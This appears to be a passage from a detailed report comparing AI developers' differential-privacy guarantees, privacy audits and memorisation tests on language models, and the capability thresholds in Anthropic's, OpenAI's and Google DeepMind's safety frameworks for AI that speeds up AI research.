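- **Custom emoji.** Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular phrase in requests for AI-generated emoji. Each device sometimes gives a random answer, much as in the coin-flip survey, so Apple can detect only phrases that hundreds of people use.
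- **Email.** Apple writes a large set of artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to some devices. Each device compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise, which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which artificial emails are most typical and can use them to improve features such as summaries.

Only devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics take part. Apple's description gave no ε, so readers know that devices add noise but not how much. After the 2017 dispute, they would also need to know whether any published ε covered one answer, one day or the whole time a device takes part.

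### Statistics about chatbot use

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish statistics about what people do with their chatbots. Google's tool for this is Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, designed to provide a formal guarantee from start to finish. It works in four stages:

1. A program turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A DP algorithm then finds the centres of clusters of similar conversations.
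2. The program counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the counts, and drops any cluster whose noisy count is too low.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The program adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. A language model writes a summary of each cluster from its most frequent keywords, without seeing the conversations.

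The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for the first three stages, plus the epsilon for the keyword list if private conversations were used to create it. The last stage adds nothing to the total because of the post-processing rule. The guarantee therefore holds even if the language model does not follow its instructions, since it receives no private text at that stage. The privacy unit is one conversation, and neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one conversation.

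The noise can remove a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and compared it with a similar system without DP. With a total ε of 17, Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the other system's topics. With a total ε of 5, it produced about 300 clusters and covered 8%. They labelled the second setting "high privacy", although its ε is well above the usual benchmark of 1.

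A more recent use of Urania has a far smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. Its published statistics together have ε ≤ 0.04 and δ = 0, with one conversation as the unit of privacy. An attacker with a 5% false positive rate could detect at most 5.2% of the conversations, compared with 5% by guessing.

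Random sampling probably explains part of this low figure. If each conversation in a large pool enters the analysis with probability q, then under add-or-remove an ε for the sampled data becomes

ln(1 + q · (e^ε − 1))

for the pool as a whole. With a 1% sample, for instance, an ε of 1.6 becomes 0.039. Tucker-Ray and colleagues did select conversations by this kind of sampling, but their privacy accounting gives neither the sampling rate nor the neighbouring rule.

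The unit of privacy also matters here, because the guarantee of ε = 0.04 covers a single image conversation. Someone with 50 image conversations in the pool has a guarantee of ε = 50 × 0.04 = 2. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* notes that the original Urania also sets no fixed limit on a person's privacy loss, because the limit grows with the number of conversations.

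OpenAI claims to use DP for Signals, a public dataset about how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the version with data up to December 2025. OpenAI drew 100,000 conversations from each month, removed personal details, separated the messages from user accounts and had a language model sort them into categories. It then added noise to the published totals so that the presence of "any single individual (or small group)" would not meaningfully change them.

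This wording suggests that the unit is a person, which would be stronger protection than Urania's. But OpenAI's description doesn't give ε, δ or a formal neighbouring rule. It also doesn't mention a cap on how many messages one person can contribute, which a person-level guarantee normally needs. For a later release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) moved the details of the method to a separate data dictionary, which is the place to check for the current parameters.

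Microsoft and Meta have mainly used DP to collect or publish data. In 2017, Microsoft described a local DP system for Windows usage statistics. Facebook published the dataset of shared links with a guarantee of ρ = 0.0728. Neither guarantee covers training a language model.

### Clio, a system without a formal guarantee

Anthropic has a tool called Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, for studying how people use its Claude models. Like Urania, Clio groups similar conversations and describes each group, but it does not add calibrated noise. It relies instead on four layers of protection (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). First, a language model summarises each conversation and is told to leave out private information. The system then discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Next, a model describes the remaining clusters, again without private information.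 A final check removes any description that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to such rich descriptions. Urania avoids this difficulty by writing its summaries from keywords alone, but this loses detail. Liu and colleagues object that Clio's protection depends on how well a language model follows instructions, which may change in the model's next version.

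Anthropic's case for Clio therefore rests on tests. In an early audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters. In a larger test in 2026, three outside research groups designed studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the researchers received only group descriptions and totals, which Anthropic has also published.

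Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the specialists couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from synthetic chats in a local copy of Clio, and they argue that Anthropic's audit did not adequately rule out attacks like theirs. Kairouz works at Google and co-wrote *Urania*, so he has some stake in this comparison.

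The two companies also disagree about what counts as a leak. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed "low" frustration and 29% "medium". If every conversation must fall into one of three categories, the remaining one was "high". Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or small group. Differential privacy limits any inference about a single conversation, whether or not anyone can yet tell whose it was. Anthropic's approach allows more detailed results, but it depends on correctly predicting what else an attacker might know.

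Clio's rules protect individual users better than Urania's in one respect. Clio requires each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations, so one person who chats constantly can't meet the threshold alone. Urania's threshold counts only conversations.

The published descriptions also cover only one use of Clio. Anthropic runs a different version to find misuse, and its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that a small number of authorised staff can link that version's results to individual accounts.

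### Promises about storage and training

Forlini (2026) reported in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that the two companies also competed in 2026 over how long they keep business customers' data. Under "zero data retention", a developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them.

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for customers' usage logs from its flagship model, Fable. Li Jia reports in *AI数据隐私担忧升温* (September 2026) that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton responded by restricting their use of the model. Anthropic then offered some customers the option of storing the logs on their own servers, but kept the right to withdraw this option.

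OpenAI responded in August with a preview of a system that looks for misuse across several conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff would not have access to the underlying text. In *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI says its automated systems can still send it "limited safety signals".

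These promises mainly concern who holds the raw data, while a DP guarantee concerns what others can learn from a published result. A small ε does not protect a customer from a data breach at the developer. A short storage period does not limit what a model reveals if the developer trained on the data before deleting it.

A promise not to train on a conversation is closer to DP. If the developer keeps the promise, the conversation has no influence on the model, which amounts to ε = 0 for that conversation, the strongest guarantee DP can give. Li reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say their standard business contracts rule out training on customers' inputs and the models' outputs.

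However, such a promise may have exceptions. Both companies collect some metadata (information about how customers use a product), and OpenAI's chief research officer has said the company uses some of it to improve its models. A company can also change its terms for future data, as Anthropic did with storage. A DP guarantee also requires trust, because outsiders usually can't watch the training run. But once a developer has trained and released a model with DP, a later policy change can't weaken the guarantee for that model.

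OpenAI lists some other safeguards for ChatGPT in a privacy overview. Users can choose whether OpenAI uses their conversations to improve its models, and it separates the conversations it does use from user accounts. It also trains its models not to repeat training data. This training may well prevent many leaks in ordinary use, but it puts no limit on what a determined attacker could extract.

### The claims side by side

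The table sets out the five parts of a complete claim for the main systems. "Not stated" refers to the descriptions discussed above.

| System | Definition and parameters | Unit | Neighbouring rule | Data and release covered | Who must be trusted with raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | Approximate DP, ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Sequence of 1,024 tokens | Blank-out | Pretraining text; model weights | Google |
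| Gboard models | zCDP, also published as ε from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Device | Blank-out | Typed text in one training run; keyboard model | Typed text stays on the phone, but Google must add the noise |
| Apple Intelligence trends | Local DP, parameters not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Emoji requests and email comparisons; usage trends | Nobody outside the device |
| Gemini image study | Pure DP, ε ≤ 0.04 | Conversation | Not stated (add-or-remove in the original Urania) | Sampled conversations; published statistics | Google |
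| OpenAI Signals, data to December 2025 | DP, parameters not stated | Apparently a person | Not stated | Sampled ChatGPT messages; published statistics | OpenAI |
| Clio | No formal definition | None; minimum numbers of accounts and conversations | None | Sampled conversations; group descriptions and totals | Anthropic |

Only a few pairs of claims can be ranked:

| Pair | Can readers rank them? | Reason or missing fact |
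|---|---|---|
| Two Gboard models | As published | The unit, rule and δ are the same, so the model with the lower ε has the stronger guarantee |
| Zero retention and 30-day retention | As published, for storage time only | Zero days is shorter than 30 |
| VaultGemma and a Gboard model | With one more fact | The number of training sequences that contain a person's text |
| Gboard and Apple Intelligence | With one more fact | Apple's ε for everything one device sends |
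| Gemini image study and Signals | With one more fact | OpenAI's ε and δ for one person |
| VaultGemma and the Gemini image study | Not at all | They protect different data in different kinds of release |
| Urania and Clio | Not at all | Clio has no ε, and Urania's ε does not measure actual leaks |
| A DP guarantee and a memorisation rate | Not at all | The first is a limit on all attacks, and the second is the result of one test |
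| A DP guarantee and a retention period | Not at all | They address different risks |

Clio can't be ranked against any of the formal guarantees, for the same reason it can't be ranked against Urania's. VaultGemma also can't be ranked against Signals or Apple Intelligence, because it protects different data in a different kind of release. The Gemini study and Apple Intelligence both measure usage, but ranking them would require knowing Apple's ε and privacy unit.

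How VaultGemma's guarantee compares with those of Gboard's models depends partly on how many training sequences a person's text fills. For someone whose text fills one sequence and who owns one phone, VaultGemma's ε of 2 falls between those of the best and worst keyboard models, with an almost equal δ. If the person's text fills seven sequences, VaultGemma's guarantee is ε = 14 with a much larger δ, which is weaker than that of any keyboard model in Google's list. Google could count the sequences from each document, but it probably can't count those from each person, because web pages often don't identify their authors. In the announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that user-level DP would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom.

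The Gemini study and Signals would also have a crossover point. If OpenAI disclosed that Signals satisfied pure DP with ε = 1 for each person, Google's guarantee would be stronger for someone with 10 conversations in its pool, at ε = 0.4, but OpenAI's would be stronger for someone with more than 25.

### The leading chatbots

No developer appears to have published a DP guarantee covering the whole training of a leading general-purpose model. VaultGemma's model card describes it as the largest open model pretrained with formal DP when it was released in September 2025, but at one billion parameters it is too small to be a leading model. For the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, readers have to rely on filtering, memorisation tests and promises about which data the developer uses.

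Google's ε of 0.04, the lowest in the table, applies to the conversations used for a report on how people use Gemini. It gives no guarantee for the text on which Google trained the model, although a reader could easily assume that it does.

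## Can tests of a finished model replace a shared definition?

Developers state their guarantees for different units and neighbouring rules, so an alternative is to attack every model in the same way and compare what leaks. This comparison could include the leading chatbots, which have no DP guarantee for their training. Researchers mostly use two kinds of test. In a privacy audit, they try to work out whether particular records were in the training data, and convert their success rate into a lower bound on ε. In a memorisation test, they give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it produces the rest.

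### A privacy audit, step by step

An audit turns the guessing game behind the definition of DP into an experiment. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, describe a typical version:

1. The auditor chooses a target record, known as a canary, and prepares two datasets. One contains the canary, and the other has a blank in its place.
2. The auditor picks one of the datasets at random and trains a model on it.
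3. The attacker gives the result a score, for example for how well the model predicts the canary. If the score is above a cutoff, the attacker guesses that the canary was in the data.
4. The auditor repeats this many times and counts the wrong guesses of both kinds.
5. The auditor converts the error rates into a lower limit on ε.

The last step rearranges the limit that DP sets on the attacker's true positive rate:

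ε ≥ ln( (true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ).

The mirror-image inequality gives another lower limit, and the auditor reports the larger of the two. Because the counts vary by chance, *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses a cautiously low estimate of the true positive rate and a cautiously high estimate of the false positive rate.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The attacker guesses that the canary was present for 300 of the models trained with it and for 50 of the others. The raw rates of 30% and 5% would give ε ≥ 1.8. With 95% confidence, however, the auditor can only say that the true positive rate is at least 27% and the false positive rate at most 6.5%, which gives ε ≥ 1.4. A developer's claim of ε = 1 would therefore almost certainly be wrong. A claim of ε = 2 would be consistent with the result, but so would ε = 20.

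The number of runs also limits what an audit can detect. Even if the attacker guessed correctly for all 2,000 models, the auditor could prove only that ε ≥ 5.6.

Training a large language model thousands of times is too expensive. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how researchers instead plant many independent canaries in a single training run and count each one as a separate trial. This gives a weaker result. In their review of audit methods, Annamalai and colleagues report that the best single-run audits of DP-SGD reach a lower limit on ε of about 4.5 when the stated value is 8, even if the attacker can watch every training step and insert gradients.

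### Why passing an audit proves little

An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't establish one, because a low result may only mean that the attack was weak. In one experiment, Annamalai and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of T-shirts from pictures of trousers, with settings that should have given ε = 1. They compared three attackers:

| What the attacker controls | Lower limit on ε |
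|---|---|
| The canary's gradient | Below 1 |
| The canary's gradient and one other gradient in each batch | 3.55 |
| Every gradient | 4.06 |

An auditor who tried only the weakest attacker would have found nothing wrong, although the real privacy loss was about four times the stated figure. The last value was measured on a simplified version of DP-SGD. So if one developer's audit gives 0.9 and another's gives 3.5, the whole difference may come from the attackers the auditors chose.

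Without a shared definition, auditors also have to decide whether to plant one record or everything from one invented person, and whether to compare the canary with a blank or with a substitute. The substitution audits described earlier measured privacy losses above the add-or-remove limit on models that satisfied their guarantees. Annamalai and colleagues found that several important audit papers don't state their neighbouring rule. They recommend an "Auditing Card" listing the definition, neighbouring rule, sampling method, attacker and confidence interval.

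Outsiders also can't plant canaries in a finished model. They could instead compare texts that were in the training data with texts that weren't, but Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, show how this can go wrong. Suppose the training texts are books from before 2020 and the others are from after 2023. An attacker can tell them apart by their topics and vocabulary without learning anything from the model. A careless auditor would then conclude that a mechanism leaks even if it ignores its data completely.

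They solve this by estimating how easily someone could separate the two groups without the model, and correcting the audit for it. This method gave useful lower limits for an image classifier and for GPT-2 small, but it needs two groups of texts that are reasonably similar. In *Two numbers from VaultGemma* (May 2026), Dreben concluded that outsiders still had no mature method for auditing a language model pretrained with DP.

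### Why VaultGemma scored both 0% and 7.6%

Anyone who can query a model and has some text that was probably in its training data can test it for memorisation. Google took about one million passages from VaultGemma's training data, spread uniformly across its sources. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether the model's next 50 tokens matched the original. *VaultGemma* reports that Google detected no memorisation, even when allowing differences of up to 10%. The same test detected memorisation in every version of Gemma trained without DP. If the passages were a fair random sample, finding none in a million means the model probably reproduces fewer than about three in a million passages of this kind.

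Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test in 2026 on passages that they expected to be easier to extract. They took these from a benchmark based on the Pile, a public collection of text. By their description, each passage appears at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens always have the same continuation. They tested 14,460 passages and counted exact matches:

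| Model | One try | Best of five tries |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | Not tested |

VaultGemma therefore reproduced about 1,100 of the passages word for word.

Both results are compatible with Google's guarantee, which weakens quickly for text that appears in several training sequences. For a passage in five sequences, the guarantee is only ε = 10, which allows the model to be 22,000 times as likely to produce the passage as a model that never saw it. For a passage in 14 or more sequences, the group privacy formula gives no limit. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur far more often in VaultGemma's training data. Diwan and colleagues say that a uniform sample like Google's probably consists mostly of passages that occur once.

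Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that the protection DP gives against extraction also depends on how well an attacker could have guessed the text beforehand. At ε = 2, pure DP keeps an attacker's one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the text below one in 100 million, but it lets a 10% chance rise as high as 74%. A model may therefore complete a common phrase correctly without having memorised any particular document.

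This explanation doesn't work for every passage. In one of Diwan and colleagues' examples, VaultGemma completed a hash, a long string of seemingly random characters that a program computes from a file. Nobody could guess the missing half, so if Google's guarantee holds, this hash almost certainly appeared in many of the model's training sequences.

The second study has several limitations:

- **Training data.** Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check whether it contained these passages or how often.
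- **Choice of passages.** They kept only passages whose endings a model can generate from some prompt. The 7.6% is therefore a rate for unusually easy targets, not for ordinary text.
- **Model size.** Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is the right size but had different training data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of DP.
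- **Number of copies.** *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from* (2025) uses 1,000 passages from what appears to be the same benchmark, but describes them as occurring only once in the training set. If that is right, the passages may be less repetitive than Diwan and colleagues thought, though they could still be common in Google's data.

Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal details by giving VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about how to reach someone named Mark by phone. Two answers contained details that they could match to a real person through a web search. This doesn't show that the details came from the training data, and they call it "not calibrated evidence of memorization". They also didn't run this test on a model without DP, so it is unclear whether two in 200 is high or low.

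Other models show the same pattern. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* notes that developers' reports tend to find very little memorisation, while outside researchers extract training data. Its explanation is that developers don't necessarily plant the texts a model is most likely to memorise, whereas researchers look for those texts. A memorisation rate therefore depends heavily on which passages are tested, and a tester can choose them after seeing the results. Dreben proposes that developers name the tests they would accept as evidence before running them.

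### When the software doesn't match the calculation

Audits are probably most useful for catching mistakes in the guarantees. The usual calculation for DP-SGD assumes that each example has an independent chance of entering every batch, which is called Poisson sampling. Many programs instead shuffle the data, cut it into batches of equal size and work through them in order. This is faster because hardware handles equal-sized batches more efficiently.

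The difference affects privacy because random sampling makes the attacker less certain. If the program draws as many examples as the dataset contains, any given example has about a 37% chance of not appearing. With shuffling, every example appears once in each pass through the data. Researchers don't yet know how to calculate a tight guarantee for shuffling, so developers have often shuffled the data but published the ε for random sampling.

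Annamalai and colleagues measured the gap for 101 combinations of settings that two research teams had used to train image classifiers and language models. One team had stated openly that it shuffled, and the other team's code did so by default. In about two-thirds of the settings, the measured loss was substantially larger than the calculated ε. These are the largest gaps for some of the datasets:

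| Training data | Calculated ε | Measured lower limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 6.24 | 6.39 | 1.02 |
| Places-365 (photographs of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 | 1.80 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 | 3.27 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 | 4.25 |

These figures come from the simplified version of DP-SGD with an attacker who controls every gradient, so they don't show that anyone could extract data from the actual models. When Annamalai and colleagues trained real networks and used a weaker attacker, the gap depended on the batch size. For a calculated ε of 1, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 images and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. But a DP guarantee is supposed to hold against every attacker, so the published figures were wrong even if no realistic attack could exploit the error.

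Some programs don't even shuffle properly. If a program cuts the data into batches and then shuffles only the order of the batches, the same examples always stay together. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.00 for a program with this mistake, when the calculated ε was 0.1. They found the same order of steps in 290 files of public code for training without DP, or 2.6% of the files they compared. When a program shuffled only within small sections of the data, they measured an ε of 0.29, where the calculated value was also 0.1.

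Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from theory in *Scalable DP-SGD*. They write that the gap "brings into serious question" the practice of shuffling while reporting ε for random sampling. They also developed a fast way to sample at random, which pads small batches and trims large ones to a fixed size. According to the announcement of *VaultGemma*, Google's engineers started with uniform batches and then switched to this method. But *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale programs still shuffle. Two developers can therefore publish the same definition, unit and ε while only one has a valid proof.

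Testers who can see the code can find such errors with less effort. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, ran each program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers and compared the intermediate results. If one record changes an intermediate result by more than the program's stated sensitivity, the program adds too little noise. They checked 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. An attack on a finished model might have missed these errors, and it couldn't have shown where they were in the code.

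### The same attack on every model

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) came close to the ideal of a common test. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a dataset, repeating each 1 to 50 times, and fine-tuned four small language models on it. They then gave each model the text before a planted detail and checked whether the model produced the detail.

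When the models were fine-tuned without DP, their results differed clearly. With ten copies in the fine-tuning data, Gemma 2 2B revealed 88% of the details and Llama 3.2 1B revealed 64%, while Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none. At 50 copies, Gemma 3 1B revealed 62%. VaultGemma revealed 46%, because its guarantee doesn't cover fine-tuning data.

When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the same models with DP at ε = 5, they extracted none of the details, even with 50 copies. This is useful evidence because the group privacy formula guarantees no protection for 50 copies at that ε. But they also extracted nothing at ε = 3 or ε = 8, so the test couldn't rank the three guarantees. They caution that a stronger attack might succeed.

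The choice of test can also change the ranking. Noor and colleagues tried a standard score for guessing whether a record was in the training data. For several models trained without DP, the score separated planted details from unseen ones almost perfectly, but it was barely better than chance at predicting which planted details the researchers could extract. Che and colleagues prove that memorisation scores of this type can disagree with extraction in both directions.

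Even a perfect attack would not settle whether the unit of privacy should be a person or a single email. Suppose a tester plants one email in the training data of each of the two developers who announce ε = 2. The results could be identical, even though one developer protects all of a person's emails together and the other protects each email separately. To detect the difference, the tester would have to plant many emails from one invented person, which means choosing the person as the unit of privacy.

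## Do AI developers' safety thresholds mean the same thing?

AI developers also publish claims about safety. A company may announce that its new model is below a dangerous level of ability, or that the model has reached that level but has adequate protections. These claims refer to the company's safety framework, a published policy that sets out the protections for each dangerous capability. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger protections.

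Each AI developer sets its own safety thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a frontier AI safety policy. METR is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, and it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic set its threshold because faster research could make every other danger, such as help with weapons, arrive very quickly.

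### Three thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. There are two ways to meet its threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

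- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate.
- Automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The normal rate is the pace without significant help from AI. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the best pace it has seen over at least three model generations. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring a gain of nine times nine, or 81-fold.

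Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision covers a case in which AI tools make research much faster but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as meeting the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and was still applying the framework's two levels, High and Critical, in 2026. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it fully automates AI research, as shown by either a "superhuman" research-scientist agent or several months in which new generations of models take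 a fifth as long to develop as they did in 2024.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist", although models already outperform people at some narrow tasks. It adds that self-improvement was the only risk category in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 that had no outside evaluators.

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (April 2026), includes critical capability levels for machine-learning research. Under the previous version's definitions, the company reaches the acceleration level when it has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

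| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Pace of progress, or ability to replace its research staff | Help to each researcher (High); full automation or pace of progress (Critical) | Pace of progress, or ability to replace any one research team |
| Baseline | Fastest sustained pace without much help from AI | OpenAI's researchers and progress in 2024 | Past rates of progress; cost of a human team |
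| Does expected progress count? | Yes | Not in the definitions | Not in the definitions |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Google DeepMind, internally |
| What follows | Comprehensive logs of AI development, security research, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review | Security controls (High); safeguards during development (Critical) | Tighter security and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

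The consequences are as hard to compare as the definitions. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical models when it published the framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

The same AI capabilities can meet one developer's threshold but not another's. Suppose AI makes a laboratory's progress three times as fast, with more acceleration likely. That meets Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical pace, which is five times the 2024 pace. Suppose instead that AI gives every researcher an excellent assistant, but new ideas are harder to find and the overall pace doesn't change. That reaches OpenAI's High level but not Anthropic's threshold. A model that could replace all research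 staff at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but would be too expensive for Google DeepMind's automation level.

### Anthropic's announcement and METR's assessment

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic attributes the decision to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than to what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. If Anthropic's definition did not count expected progress, it might have announced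 on the same evidence that it was still below the threshold.

Anthropic's earlier statements were also close to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

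For this unusually detailed review, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

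The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up on this index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Other choices change the estimate more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods of analysis, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. A threshold of exactly two falls inside that range, so careful analysts could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

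According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

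The acceleration may also be narrower than the headline claim, because it concerns well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and much real research is messier. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would make the recent gain look too large. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, still concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

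Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety measures could keep up. Meeting the threshold does not automatically require such a pause, because Anthropic's policy commits it to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

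### Why 46% does not convert into "twice as fast"

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete, without help, assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate was 46% for October, up from 23% for March.

The 46% is a success rate for individual tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress across a whole company. To convert one into the other, we would need to know how much of researchers' time such tasks take, how much faster the researchers work as a result, and how much that speeds up AI progress.

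Cotra's analysis of Anthropic allows a rough calculation. Suppose AI makes researchers work L times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if labour and experiments matter equally, better algorithms arrive only √L times as fast. Better algorithms are themselves only part of progress, because developers also train models with more computing power. If each source normally contributes half, as in Anthropic's ninefold example, and the growth in training compute stays the same, then

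overall speed-up = (1 + √L) / 2.

Researchers would have to work nine times as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra puts the figure for Anthropic at around ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Several published figures can serve as a starting point:

| Starting figure | Further assumption | Researchers' speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks | Such tasks fill half of researchers' time | 1.3 | 1.07 |
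| OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks | Such tasks fill all of researchers' time | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code | Half of their time went to coding | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold speed-up | Their reports are accurate | 12 | 2.2 |

The figure for code compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021–2024. METR (2026) used it in a July note to estimate how much coding agents had sped up Anthropic's researchers. The speedup was more than a factor of two in all of METR's models, but only if the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

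The first two rows would be poor estimates of OpenAI's real pace. They treat the agents' work as free and ignore the time people spend checking it. They also leave out experiments that nobody would have run without agents, so the true speed-up could be much larger. The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers hand over, because the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If researchers handed over more monitoring work, the overall rate could rise without any improvement in the agents.

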